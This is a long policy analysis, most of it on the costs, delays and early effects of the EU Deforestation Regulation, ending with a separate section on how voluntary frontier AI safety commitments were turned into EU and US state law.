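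The removal of leather is the most contested change. COTANCE, the European leather industry's association, had argued for it since the law's beginnings. According to COTANCE (2026), a raw hide makes up only 1.5% of an animal's value at the slaughterhouse, or €15 for an animal worth €1,000. A rancher is unlikely to clear forest for €15, and a European tannery has little power to make the rancher reveal where the animal grazed.

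The argument about leverage is fair, but there are also reasons to keep leather in the law. Hides and beef from one animal often go to different countries. If the beef stays in Brazil and the hide goes to Italy, the EU can check that animal only through its leather. The Commission's own staff had also found that keeping leather would bring significant environmental benefits at relatively low cost to companies.

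The old list covered leather but not shoes or handbags, so a European shoemaker had to use checked leather while a foreign competitor could sell finished shoes in the EU without any check. The Commission could have ended this inconsistency by adding finished leather goods. Instead it removed leather, and gave the load on the information system as one reason. The system's limited capacity had also contributed to the law's delay.

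The Commission was stricter with other industries, and turned down 19 of the 25 product code additions and removals that companies and others had suggested. It kept preserved beef and cocoa shells on the list because it found that the benefits of keeping them outweighed the costs. By that standard, leather should have stayed too. The Commission will look at leather again in its 2030 general review.

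It also considered bringing printed goods back and decided against it. Its method measured only deforestation, but the main concern with paper is forest degradation, so the test was inconclusive. It also noted that the relevant industries didn't support the idea. Lack of industry support is an odd reason to exclude a product, because many of the companies the law covers would also prefer to avoid it.

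The new list also excludes waste. Wood Central's *EU Frees Leather and Wood Waste From EUDR* (2026) reported that companies could now exempt wood and palm oil from the law by labelling them as waste. The goods must still meet the EU's legal definition of waste, and the Commission refused to remove wood residues and sawmill by-products from the list. But inspectors have to spot a false label to enforce the definition, and waste no longer comes with a due diligence statement that might reveal one.

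Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked the changes. They appeared in the Official Journal on 17 September as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2102 and entered into force the next day, according to *EUDR product scope changes are official* (2026), a guide by Coolset, which sells compliance software. Eco-Business' *After EU deforestation exemption, leather industry seeks to rebuild trust* also reported that leather's exclusion was official.

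A separate measure in July updated the rules for the information system. Companies can now group several statements under one number, and the Commission has to publish a plan by 30 December for outages of more than an hour, including an emergency reference number for companies to use during them. EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports that companies can already enter their data. The emergency number addresses the danger Roswall described a year earlier, that a computer failure could leave goods stuck at the border. It isn't clear why the Commission couldn't have offered one in 2025.

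### Did the changes save the law or punish the prepared?

Supporters of the changes can argue that if the information system had failed on the first day, importers who had complied with the law would have had meat spoiling at the port. Governments that already disliked the law would have had a much stronger argument for suspending it. A working law that requires one statement per cargo probably protects forests better than one that requires four but whose information system fails.

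Inspectors in several member states also used some of the extra time to hold months-long trial inspections with volunteer companies, so they have practised on real supply chains before any penalties apply. The amendments left the central rules in place. Goods from land cleared after 2020 are still banned, and most importers still need the coordinates of every plot.

Lawmakers postponed the law's starting date but kept its cut-off date for deforestation. A farmer who cleared forest in 2025 could therefore sell crops from that land to Europe during the delay, but not once the law applies. Cocoa trees take several years to bear fruit, so a two-year delay offers little benefit to cocoa farmers who believe the law will start. But the cut-off date won't deter farmers who expect Europe to keep postponing the law.

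The delay left companies that had prepared on time with higher costs than those that hadn't. The invented chocolate maker spends €50 a tonne on keeping traced beans separate. If it buys 10,000 tonnes a year, it pays €1 million more over the two years than a rival that waited, though it may have recovered some of that by charging more for traced chocolate. A finance director who remembers this delay will have good reason to hold off spending the next time the EU announces a starting date.

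Forests may have lost more. The Commission originally forecast that the law would save about 72,000 hectares a year, so a two-year delay would mean losing about 144,000 hectares. Using the lowest estimate for the old timber rules instead gives roughly 60,000. Both figures are probably too high, because the forecast was for a law that had been running for several years and some companies prepared despite the delay.

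It is harder to show that the first delay caused the second. Many of the same governments wanted lighter rules before either delay, so they might have asked for changes in 2025 even if the law had started on time. But without the first delay, the law would already have been in force and much harder to postpone. Importers would have been filing statements for most of a year, the Commission would have had real traffic figures instead of forecasts, and companies that had paid for tracing would have been defending a system they were using.

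The December 2025 deal scheduled a review eight months before the new starting date, which made another attempt to amend the regulation likely. Traders, farmers and forest owners asked for more changes, but the Commission refused. Its refusal is the best evidence that one delay need not lead to another. By then the Commission had spent months on new guidance and a rebuilt information system, and another amendment would have put both in doubt.

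Condon reported in September 2026 that a briefing for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt about the law's start (*New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, 2026). At the end of October, the law was still due to apply on 30 December (Euronews, *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in*, 2026).

A recent delay to another EU law is less reassuring. On 19 November, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone methane rules for importers of oil, gas and coal from January 2027 to January 2029, as The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reported. The agreement came only six weeks before the rules were due to apply. The negotiators too said that companies and governments needed more time to prepare. Euronews' *EU delays methane rules in latest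 retreat from Green Deal* (2026) described the decision as part of a wider retreat from the EU's environmental programme.

The EU would have to pass a third delay to the Deforestation Regulation faster than either of the first two, which took 82 days from proposal to published law in 2024 and 63 days in 2025. As of early December 2026, fewer than four weeks remain before the regulation starts to apply.

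## What the Regulation costs and what it has changed so far

In May 2026, the European Commission refused to reopen the law and published new estimates of its costs and benefits. It calculated that companies would spend about €2.0 billion a year on complying, compared with €8.1 billion under the 2023 text, and that the forest saved would be worth about €7 billion a year. Most of the calculation can be reproduced with simple arithmetic, and both the cost and benefit estimates depend heavily on a few assumptions.

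### What an importer pays

The Commission assumed that complying costs an importer €10,000 a year, or €5,000 if it buys from low-risk countries. The figures cover staff time, system maintenance, data analysis and sometimes outside audits. They are averages across companies of all sizes, from small coffee roasters to multinationals.

For the 2023 law, the Commission expected 20% of importers to buy from low-risk countries. The average cost was therefore:

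0.80 × €10,000 + 0.20 × €5,000 = €9,000

The country list of May 2025 raised the share of importers paying the lower amount to 51%:

0.49 × €10,000 + 0.51 × €5,000 = €7,450

Letting importers file one statement a year instead of one per shipment also reduced costs. The Commission estimated that reporting made up about 11% of an importer's costs and that importers averaged 42 shipments a year. Filing once a year therefore saves 41/42 of the reporting cost, or 10.7% of the total. Later changes to the product list cut the number of importers from 352,000 to 275,000, and exemptions such as those for waste and packaging removed another 6.8%.

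The table applies these steps to importers alone.

| Step | Importers | Average cost | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 law | 352,000 | €9,000 | €3.17 billion |
| One statement a year | 352,000 | €8,037 | €2.83 billion |
| More low-risk countries | 352,000 | €6,653 | €2.34 billion |
| Shorter product list | 275,000 | €6,653 | €1.83 billion |
| Exemptions for waste, packaging and so on | 275,000 | €6,200 | €1.71 billion |

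On these figures, importers' costs fall by 46%, well short of the 75% that the Commission announced for companies as a whole. The other €4.9 billion or so of the €8.1 billion must fall on companies further along the supply chain and on farmers and foresters inside the EU. Their costs drop to roughly €0.3 billion, which accounts for about three quarters of the total saving. Outsiders can't check this part because the Commission's review doesn't include the number of companies and farmers in these groups. The Commission expects to publish a study behind its method in late 2026.

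The estimated savings for small farmers and foresters seem too high. The Commission assumed that each of them would have spent €500 a year under the original law and will now spend €25, because they file one declaration that lasts about 20 years. That would be right if the whole €500 had gone on filing, but the Commission put reporting at only 11% of the cost for importers. A forester selling wood from their own land has little to trace, so the real cost is probably low, but a 95% cut is still hard to justify.

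In 2021 the Commission estimated that the law would cost at most €2.35 billion a year. Its new estimate for the 2023 text, the baseline for the saving, is more than three times that, mainly because it now counts all importers instead of half of them and includes farmers and downstream companies it had left out. It had left out some of these because it assumed their costs were negligible. Reductions in those costs now account for most of the saving.

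The €10,000 figure is also uncertain. The 2021 assessment used it as the central value, with €1,000 as the low estimate and €15,000 as the high one. Importers would pay €0.17 billion a year at the low estimate and €2.6 billion at the high one, compared with €1.71 billion at the central value.

### What the total leaves out

The Commission counted only costs that recur every year. It left out the one-off costs of buying software, writing procedures and training staff and suppliers, because it couldn't compare them on an annual basis. These may be the largest costs for a company starting from nothing.

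The total also covers only companies with duties under the law, which excludes most people outside the EU. Cameroon's cocoa and coffee council, for example, is using money from a levy on cocoa exports to build a database of farmers and their plots. Brack (2026) puts the database's eventual cost at about €15 million in *How the EUDR Is Already Driving Forest Governance Reform*, a report for the research group Forest Trends.

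Governments' costs are small by comparison. The Commission estimates that enforcement will cost the member states around €18 million a year in total, and that its own work will cost €16.5 million over six years.

### What the saved forest is worth

For the benefits, the Commission took the clearing linked to covered goods that the EU imported or produced between 2015 and 2020. This averaged 208,000 hectares a year and caused 49 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. It valued what a hectare of forest provides, such as clean water and recreation, at €10,000 a year, and each tonne of emissions at €100:

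208,000 × €10,000 = €2.08 billion

49 million × €100 = €4.90 billion

Together these come to €6.98 billion, of which carbon is 70%. The Commission may have counted some of the carbon twice, because its definition of what forests provide includes climate regulation. It also didn't subtract what farmers would have earned from the land. But it left out the benefit of preventing forest degradation, so the figure for wood is too low.

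The biggest problem is that the calculation treats all 208,000 hectares as saved. The Commission acknowledges this assumption for the EU's own production and makes the same one for imports. In 2021 it expected the law to prevent at least 29% of the clearing linked to the EU, and the lowest estimate for the old timber rules was 12%. The review does not explain why the law should now prevent all such clearing, after two rounds of cuts to companies' duties.

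At 29%, the benefits fall to €2.0 billion, almost exactly what companies pay. At 12%, they are €0.8 billion, less than half the cost.

A second choice has the opposite effect. The Commission counted only one year of what each saved hectare provides, but a forest that nobody clears this year is still there next year. Counting ten years for each hectare, with no discount for later years, would make the estimated benefit ten times as large.

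| Share of the clearing that the law stops | Benefits, counting one year | Benefits, counting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €7.0 billion | €25.7 billion |
| 29% | €2.0 billion | €7.5 billion |
| 12% | €0.8 billion | €3.1 billion |

One of the Commission's assumptions is far too optimistic and another is far too cautious. Ten years of benefits from even the weakest version of the law are worth more than its €2.0 billion cost.

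That conclusion is less certain because the EU's deforestation footprint may have shrunk since 2020. The figure of 208,000 hectares is reasonable for its period, and Zantow gives 203,000 for 2017, but Trase estimated only 92,000 for 2023. Trase's estimate doesn't cover exactly the same goods as the 208,000 figure, and the Commission avoided more recent years because late farm statistics can distort the estimates. If 92,000 is closer to the truth, a law that stopped 12% of the clearing would bring benefits of about €1.4 billion even over ten years, which is less than it would cost. If the law stopped 29%, the benefits would be €3.3 billion and would still exceed the costs.

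All of these figures hold only if the clearing stops altogether. If the same land is cleared for a buyer in another country, the benefit is zero.

### What companies report

The Regulation has not yet applied to anyone, so the evidence of its effects concerns preparation for it. The largest survey of companies is Forest 500, whose latest results appear in Global Canopy's *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026). Researchers collected more than 270,000 pieces of information from the websites of the 500 companies with the most influence over nine commodities. A company's promises count for a quarter of its score, and the rest depends on how it carries them out, reports on them and has them verified.

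They sorted the companies into 19 leaders, 168 laggards with no deforestation commitment, and 313 in between, with partial commitments or weak follow-through. Of the companies in between, 132 reported action in 2025 that they hadn't reported in 2024. FriGol, a Brazilian meatpacker, joined a programme for tracing cattle through indirect suppliers and cited the Regulation as a reason. The tyre maker Bridgestone committed to tracing its rubber to the place of production.

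The number of companies with a public system for tracing goods also rose, though not by much.

| Commodity | Companies with a tracing system, 2024 | 2025 | Companies reporting that over half their volume is free of deforestation and other land conversion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 33% | 39% | 14% |
| Pulp and paper | 20% | 25% | 13% |
| Coffee | 14% | 18% | 5% |
| Leather | 29% | 33% | 1% |
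| Cocoa | 26% | 29% | 9% |
| Soy | 23% | 26% | 7% |
| Palm oil | 49% | 50% | 40% |
| Rubber | 23% | 24% | 0% |
| Beef | 30% | 30% | 7% |

Palm oil is far ahead of the other commodities but barely changed. Rollscane (2026), in *Forest 500 data shows regulation is driving corporate action*, attributes its lead to two decades of consumer campaigns, so the law doesn't explain it. Beef, the biggest cause of forest clearing, didn't change at all. Leather companies improved their tracing in the year before the Commission dropped leather from the law, which weakens the industry's argument that tracing hides is impractical.

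Nestlé, one of the law's strongest supporters, reported that at least 80% of its supply of five commodities was free of deforestation and conversion, but only 46% of its cocoa was.

### Does the data show that regulation drives action?

Global Canopy's data do not fully support its title. Of the 500 companies, 68 mentioned the Regulation in documents about their work on deforestation, 45 of them in connection with tracing, and the other 432 did not mention it. Global Canopy calls this the tip of an iceberg, since companies also make decisions in private. That is plausible, but a company may also mention a law in a sustainability report when describing something it was going to do anyway.

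The survey has no comparison group. In 2025 the Regulation covered all nine commodities, so the data can't show whether tracing improved faster for covered goods than for others, such as maize. Comparing companies that sell to the EU with similar ones that don't would help. The differences between commodities offer a weak test, since the law should matter most where Europe buys a large share. Europe's share is far higher for coffee and cocoa than for soy, but tracing rose by four percentage points for coffee and three each for cocoa and soy. These increases don't follow Europe's share, though they are small and the companies mostly sell to many markets.

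Global Canopy campaigns for the law and called for "swift and robust implementation" in its *Feedback to the public consultation on proposed changes to the EUDR* (2026). The most favourable reading of the numbers therefore comes from an organisation that wants the law to succeed. This doesn't make the counts wrong, and the companies' documents are public.

### What governments have built

Governments in producing countries have done things that individual companies couldn't, such as registering all of a country's cocoa farmers. Brack counted more than 60 government initiatives linked to the Regulation in at least 25 countries by February 2026. Nineteen countries were working on a tracing system for at least one commodity, 12 were registering farmers and 11 were mapping farms or land. Only seven were reviewing or reforming their laws.

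By September 2025 Uganda had mapped the farms of 1.5 million coffee growers, after assuring them that it wouldn't use the register to tax them. Ghana finished registering its cocoa farmers and mapping their farms in 2025, and now tags each bag of beans with a scannable code so that buyers can follow it to the port. Brack reports that the system has already helped settle disputes over land boundaries and over what purchasing clerks owe farmers.

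Brack didn't assess the quality of the entries on this list, and notes that many are announcements of plans. In July 2025 Cameroon's government claimed that geolocation and tracing systems covered 99% of its cocoa and coffee regions, while the European Forest Institute, a research organisation, estimated that about half of the cocoa traded had a known location. Kenya planned to map all its coffee plots by the end of 2025, and had covered 30% of its coffee areas between July and September. Liberia promised in 2021 to trace all its cocoa by 2026, but has made little progress.

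Several of the systems are also older than the law, which entered into force in June 2023.

| Country | System | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | Electronic tracing of individual cattle | 2011 |
| Argentina | VISEC, a voluntary platform for soy and beef | 2019 |
| Ethiopia | Tracking of coffee from district trading posts to export | 2022 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Mandatory tracing of cocoa and coffee | September 2023 |
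| Uganda | Registration of coffee farms with their location | 2024 |
| Tanzania | National coffee registry | September 2024 |

Uruguay started tracing cattle in 2011, so the Regulation can't have been the cause. Côte d'Ivoire passed its tracing law only about three months after the Regulation entered into force, so work on the law must have begun earlier, though perhaps with the EU's plans in mind.

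### How much the law can take credit for

The best evidence that the Regulation has had an effect is changes with no other obvious purpose. The European Forest Institute's *Assessment of producer-country early responses to the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) describes several in its eight case studies. Thailand and Malaysia set up government committees on the Regulation. Ghana timed the launch of its tracing system to fit the EU's schedule and promised to supply reports that importers could use for their checks. Indonesia started adding plot locations to its existing timber system.

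The law probably sped up work that had already begun. The head of Tanzania's coffee board said in September 2025 that the Regulation had given it "the market push" to build its farmer registry properly. The board was running an event with the EU's delegation that month, so it had a reason to speak well of the Regulation. Vietnamese coffee exporters had no such reason, but they complained a month later that another delay would lose them the lead they had gained by preparing early.

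Brack also found the most activity in cocoa and coffee, where Europe's share of the market is largest. One would expect this pattern if the law were the cause, and it is better evidence than anything in the company data. The European Forest Institute adds that a country's institutions matter. Ghana has a single cocoa board and Colombia has a strong coffee federation, and both moved faster than countries where many private traders compete.

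The main difficulty in crediting the law with these changes is that the EU and its member states also paid for much of the work. The institute says its cases lean towards countries with active foreign support. Some of these systems might therefore have appeared if the EU had offered the money without passing the law, and the evidence can't separate the law's effect from the money's. Brack thinks donors should back reforms that governments already want, which suggests he thinks the law creates the demand for reform and the money helps.

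Much of the published evidence also comes from people with a stake in the answer. The Commission takes its count of initiatives from Brack and several of its tracing examples from Sotirov's *The EU Deforestation Regulation Is Already Delivering Results*, a brief written for the campaign group Environmental Action Germany. Both Brack and Sotirov argue against weakening the law further. Brack concludes that the initiatives "conclusively" demonstrate the law's impact. They do show that governments responded, but neither he nor the institute measured whether farmers cleared less forest, and a farm register can't show that.

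### Clean goods for Europe, the rest for everyone else

Trade diversion is the simplest reason to expect little from the law. Suppose a region exports 100 tonnes of soy, of which 10 come from newly cleared land, and Europe buys 14. The exporters supply Europe from the other 90 tonnes and sell everything else elsewhere, including the 10 from cleared land. Europe's deforestation footprint falls to zero, but the farmers who cleared forest still sell their whole crop.

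In this example, the only cost of diversion is keeping the beans separate, because there is far more clean soy than Europe needs. For the same reason, farmers earn no premium for clean beans. The law starts to affect farmers when Europe wants more clean, traceable goods than exporters can easily find. This is much more likely for cocoa, because a lot of Ivorian cocoa is hard to trace and Europe buys too much of it for exporters to give up the European market.

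Even then, a trader short of traceable beans would first map more existing farms before it worried about new clearing. Clearing falls only if farmers expect to lose money on cocoa from new land, which depends on how much less other buyers pay for it.

There are early signs that some businesses will comply only for the goods they sell in Europe. The European Forest Institute found that Thai rubber producers and Indonesian wood producers were testing systems that kept only their EU-bound goods separate. Domino's Pizza set a deadline for ensuring that its business partners complied, but only for its European markets. Brack calls this pattern "compliance islands" and thinks private companies are prone to it, while national systems can also cover goods sold elsewhere.

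He is partly right. A national register covers every farmer, including those whose beans go to China, but it doesn't stop anyone from buying beans grown on cleared land. To prevent that, the government would have to enforce its own forest laws, or other importing countries would have to adopt rules similar to the EU's. An official at Liberia's farm regulator said in January 2026 that the Chinese embassy had brought up the Regulation when they discussed selling Liberian products in China. But the official was trying to persuade people at home to take the law seriously, and one conversation is weak evidence that Chinese demand is changing.

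### Farmers who can't prove it

The law could do harm if importers drop farmers who have cleared no forest but can't prove it. An importer choosing between a mapped cooperative and 400 unmapped smallholders has a reason to prefer the cooperative. Going by the institute's estimate, that puts roughly half of Cameroon's cocoa at a disadvantage.

Brack reports that many importers, to be safe, also ask farmers for a formal land title, which the law does not require. Farmers who hold land by custom are unlikely to have one. Malaysia planned to raise the issue with the EU in 2025, because people who hold land under native customary rights generally have no proof of ownership.

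So far there is more fear of exclusion than evidence of it. The European Forest Institute describes the risks as "localised". Its clearest example is Malaysia, where independent mills that buy from individual smallholders have reportedly found it harder to prepare for the European market, though they supply only a small part of what Malaysia sells to Europe. The institute didn't count farmers who had lost a buyer, and it studied countries that get a lot of outside help, where exclusion is least likely. In a separate summary, it warned that risks of exclusion persist despite efforts to register farmers and map their plots (European Forest Institute, 2026). Because of the delays, no importer has yet had to refuse a farmer's beans, which may also explain the lack of documented cases.

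### Where national law gets in the way

Cocoa grown legally in Côte d'Ivoire can still be barred from the EU. The country's forest code counts clearing as deforestation only in state forests. Elsewhere, a farmer may legally turn forest into a cocoa farm under certain conditions, but the EU won't accept the cocoa if the forest was cleared after 2020. The African cocoa standard that Côte d'Ivoire is making compulsory also allows harvesting in some regrown forests, which the EU's rule might not, so cocoa that meets the standard could still be refused.

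Cocoa can also pass the EU's deforestation test but fail its legality test. Farmers grow a lot of cocoa inside Ivorian "classified forests", where they may have no legal right to farm, and some of that land was cleared long before the EU's 2020 cutoff. An importer would need accurate maps of the forest boundaries to identify this cocoa, and Brack found that the available maps contradict each other.

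Côte d'Ivoire also requires exporters to buy a minimum share of their cocoa from local suppliers, who collect it through middlemen. Each middleman makes tracing harder, so the Regulation gives importers a reason to buy directly from farmers. Exporters have to satisfy both the Ivorian requirement and the importers.

Some of this difficulty may do good. All eight countries in the institute's study have compared their laws with the Regulation's list and found similar problems, including overlapping land rights, farms on protected land and child labour. Laos has since moved ahead with granting land titles in forest areas. But cocoa farmers with unclear claims to their land will need those claims settled well before most governments can finish reforming land law.

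### Ready to enforce?

By autumn 2026 the information system was running again, and some inspectors had tested whether the national systems in Ghana and Ethiopia could supply the information that importers need. In its May review the Commission reported "steady progress" on the national laws needed for enforcement, but it didn't say how many member states had finished theirs. In July, Luxembourg's environment ministry was still announcing help for companies (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Announces Support Framework to Meet European Deforestation Obligations*, 2026).

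Companies' readiness is just as hard to judge. About 33,000 people have attended the Commission's online training on the information system since October 2024. Even if each worked for a different importer, they would represent only 12% of the 275,000 importers. However, most small importers have until June 2027 to comply, and some will pay a service provider to file for them. In late October, Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026) listed inaccurate data, complicated supply chains and fairness to smallholders as persistent problems.

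The Commission's figures give a rough idea of how thorough the inspections can be. If 51% of the 275,000 importers buy from low-risk countries and the rest from standard-risk ones, the minimum inspection rates of 1% and 3% mean about 5,400 inspections a year across the EU. The €18 million that the Commission expects member states to spend works out to about €3,300 per inspection. In practice there will be less, because authorities also have to check downstream companies and European producers, and run their offices. That pays for a few days with a company's documents and some satellite images, but few trips to countries such as Cameroon.

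The strictest inspection rate, 9%, will rarely apply because the four high-risk countries are all under EU or UN sanctions, and importers shouldn't be buying covered goods from them directly. Brack points out that the rate matters mainly for goods finished in other countries, such as chairs made in China from Russian timber. These goods will be hard to find because inspectors must first prove where the wood came from, and sellers have most reason to hide that.

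## How voluntary AI safety commitments have been turned into law

AI developers made their first joint safety promises to a government in July 2023. By January 2026, the EU and California had made parts of those promises compulsory, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The promises and most of these laws concern frontier models, the most capable models of their day, which only a few companies can afford to build.

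### Promises in Washington and Seoul

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined over the following year. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists them. The companies would:

- test their models by attacking them, with outside help (red-teaming)
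- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- make AI-generated images and sound identifiable
- publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do
- research risks to society, such as discrimination
- build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change

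Promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released. The companies intended to keep their promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Some promises called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would check the companies or hold them to account, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out.

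At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The framework would define the level at which risks became intolerable and how the company would stay below it. If it couldn't, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", a stronger commitment than any on the White House list.

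Some supporters of the voluntary commitments already expected laws to follow. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, thought the commitments would help lay the foundation for regulation.

### Did the companies keep their word?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that would justify a yes. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them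 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it scored zero, and there are good reasons not to describe such defences in public. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise to protect weights barely applied to them. The method could also be too generous, because companies got credit for things they might have done anyway, such as safety research. Outsiders would have struggled to do much better, since nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises.

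The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories by November 2025, after some late additions. Eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had not published a framework months after the deadline.

Four developers agreed at a UK summit in November 2023 to let their models be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

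The frameworks that companies did publish commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so overly strict criteria do not fully explain the low scores.

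Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its limit if it hasn't defined one.

Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. They used a benchmark from SaferAI, the research group where they did the work, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly cautious about the frameworks, finding that outside checks on whether developers follow them remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

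### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put stronger safeguards in place or pause development and release.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a version that no longer contains the promise to pause. One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. Finally, it argued that if it slowed down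 by itself, less careful developers could take the lead.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start from a high standard for future models, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. It now starts from a lower standard and will go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights is now a recommendation to the whole industry.

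Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new kinds of disclosure. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it thinks they add significant risk. Outside experts have to review a report only under narrow conditions.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, were critical of the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest weaker policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their view is reasonable, but the old promise had some value even with its escape clause. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge that it was lowering its safeguards because a competitor had done so, and it had promised to press the US government for regulation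 if that happened. The new policy makes such a public acknowledgement less likely.

Other developers have tied their safeguards to their rivals' behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protections. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

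Anthropic revised its policy four more times by July 2026. At the end of November it delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). So a company can slow down without a written promise, but Anthropic also chose how long the delay would last.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

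The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have heavier duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

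AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and protect the weights. The EU AI Act adds mandatory incident reports and fines. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have to give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, so the code turns the Seoul promise of a framework into something close to a legal duty. However, the public may see only a summary of the framework.

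The code also comes closest to the Seoul promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous. Signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the model's risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, while the AI Office monitors.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and can't retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

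The biggest change is that companies now face legal consequences for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is unclear. A framework is hard to violate if it is full of phrases like "may consider." The fine is also small, because the law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue.

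Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and explain any material change within 30 days. This partly solves the problem Stelling and colleagues identified, that outsiders couldn't tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so California may be able to enforce less than Anthropic promises in its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

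New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

| Law | Earlier promise it makes compulsory | What it adds | What it leaves open |
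|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Testing, protecting weights and writing a framework | Incident reports and fines of up to 3% of turnover | How much risk is acceptable, which the company decides |
| California SB 53 | Publishing a framework and a report on each new model | Incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers and fines | How strict the framework is, which the company decides |
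| New York RAISE Act | Publishing a framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | How strict the framework is, which the company decides |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside checks, which some White House promises called for | Annual independent audits from 2028 | How to audit, since the industry has no common standard |

The audits could matter most, because most of the compliance studies share the weakness of relying on self-reporting. But auditors will have to work out how to assess a frontier developer before 2028, and they won't learn much from auditing one against a vague framework.

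### Where the developers stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed White House promises that anticipated regulation, but in 2024 they opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at it. The bill was stricter than SB 53 and would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

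SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure, followed a year later. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code or reached a testing agreement with the US government. The largest developers were already publishing frameworks, so SB 53 required much less new work from them than SB 1047 would have.

OpenAI's position changed the most. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

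In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which Meta still has to obey.

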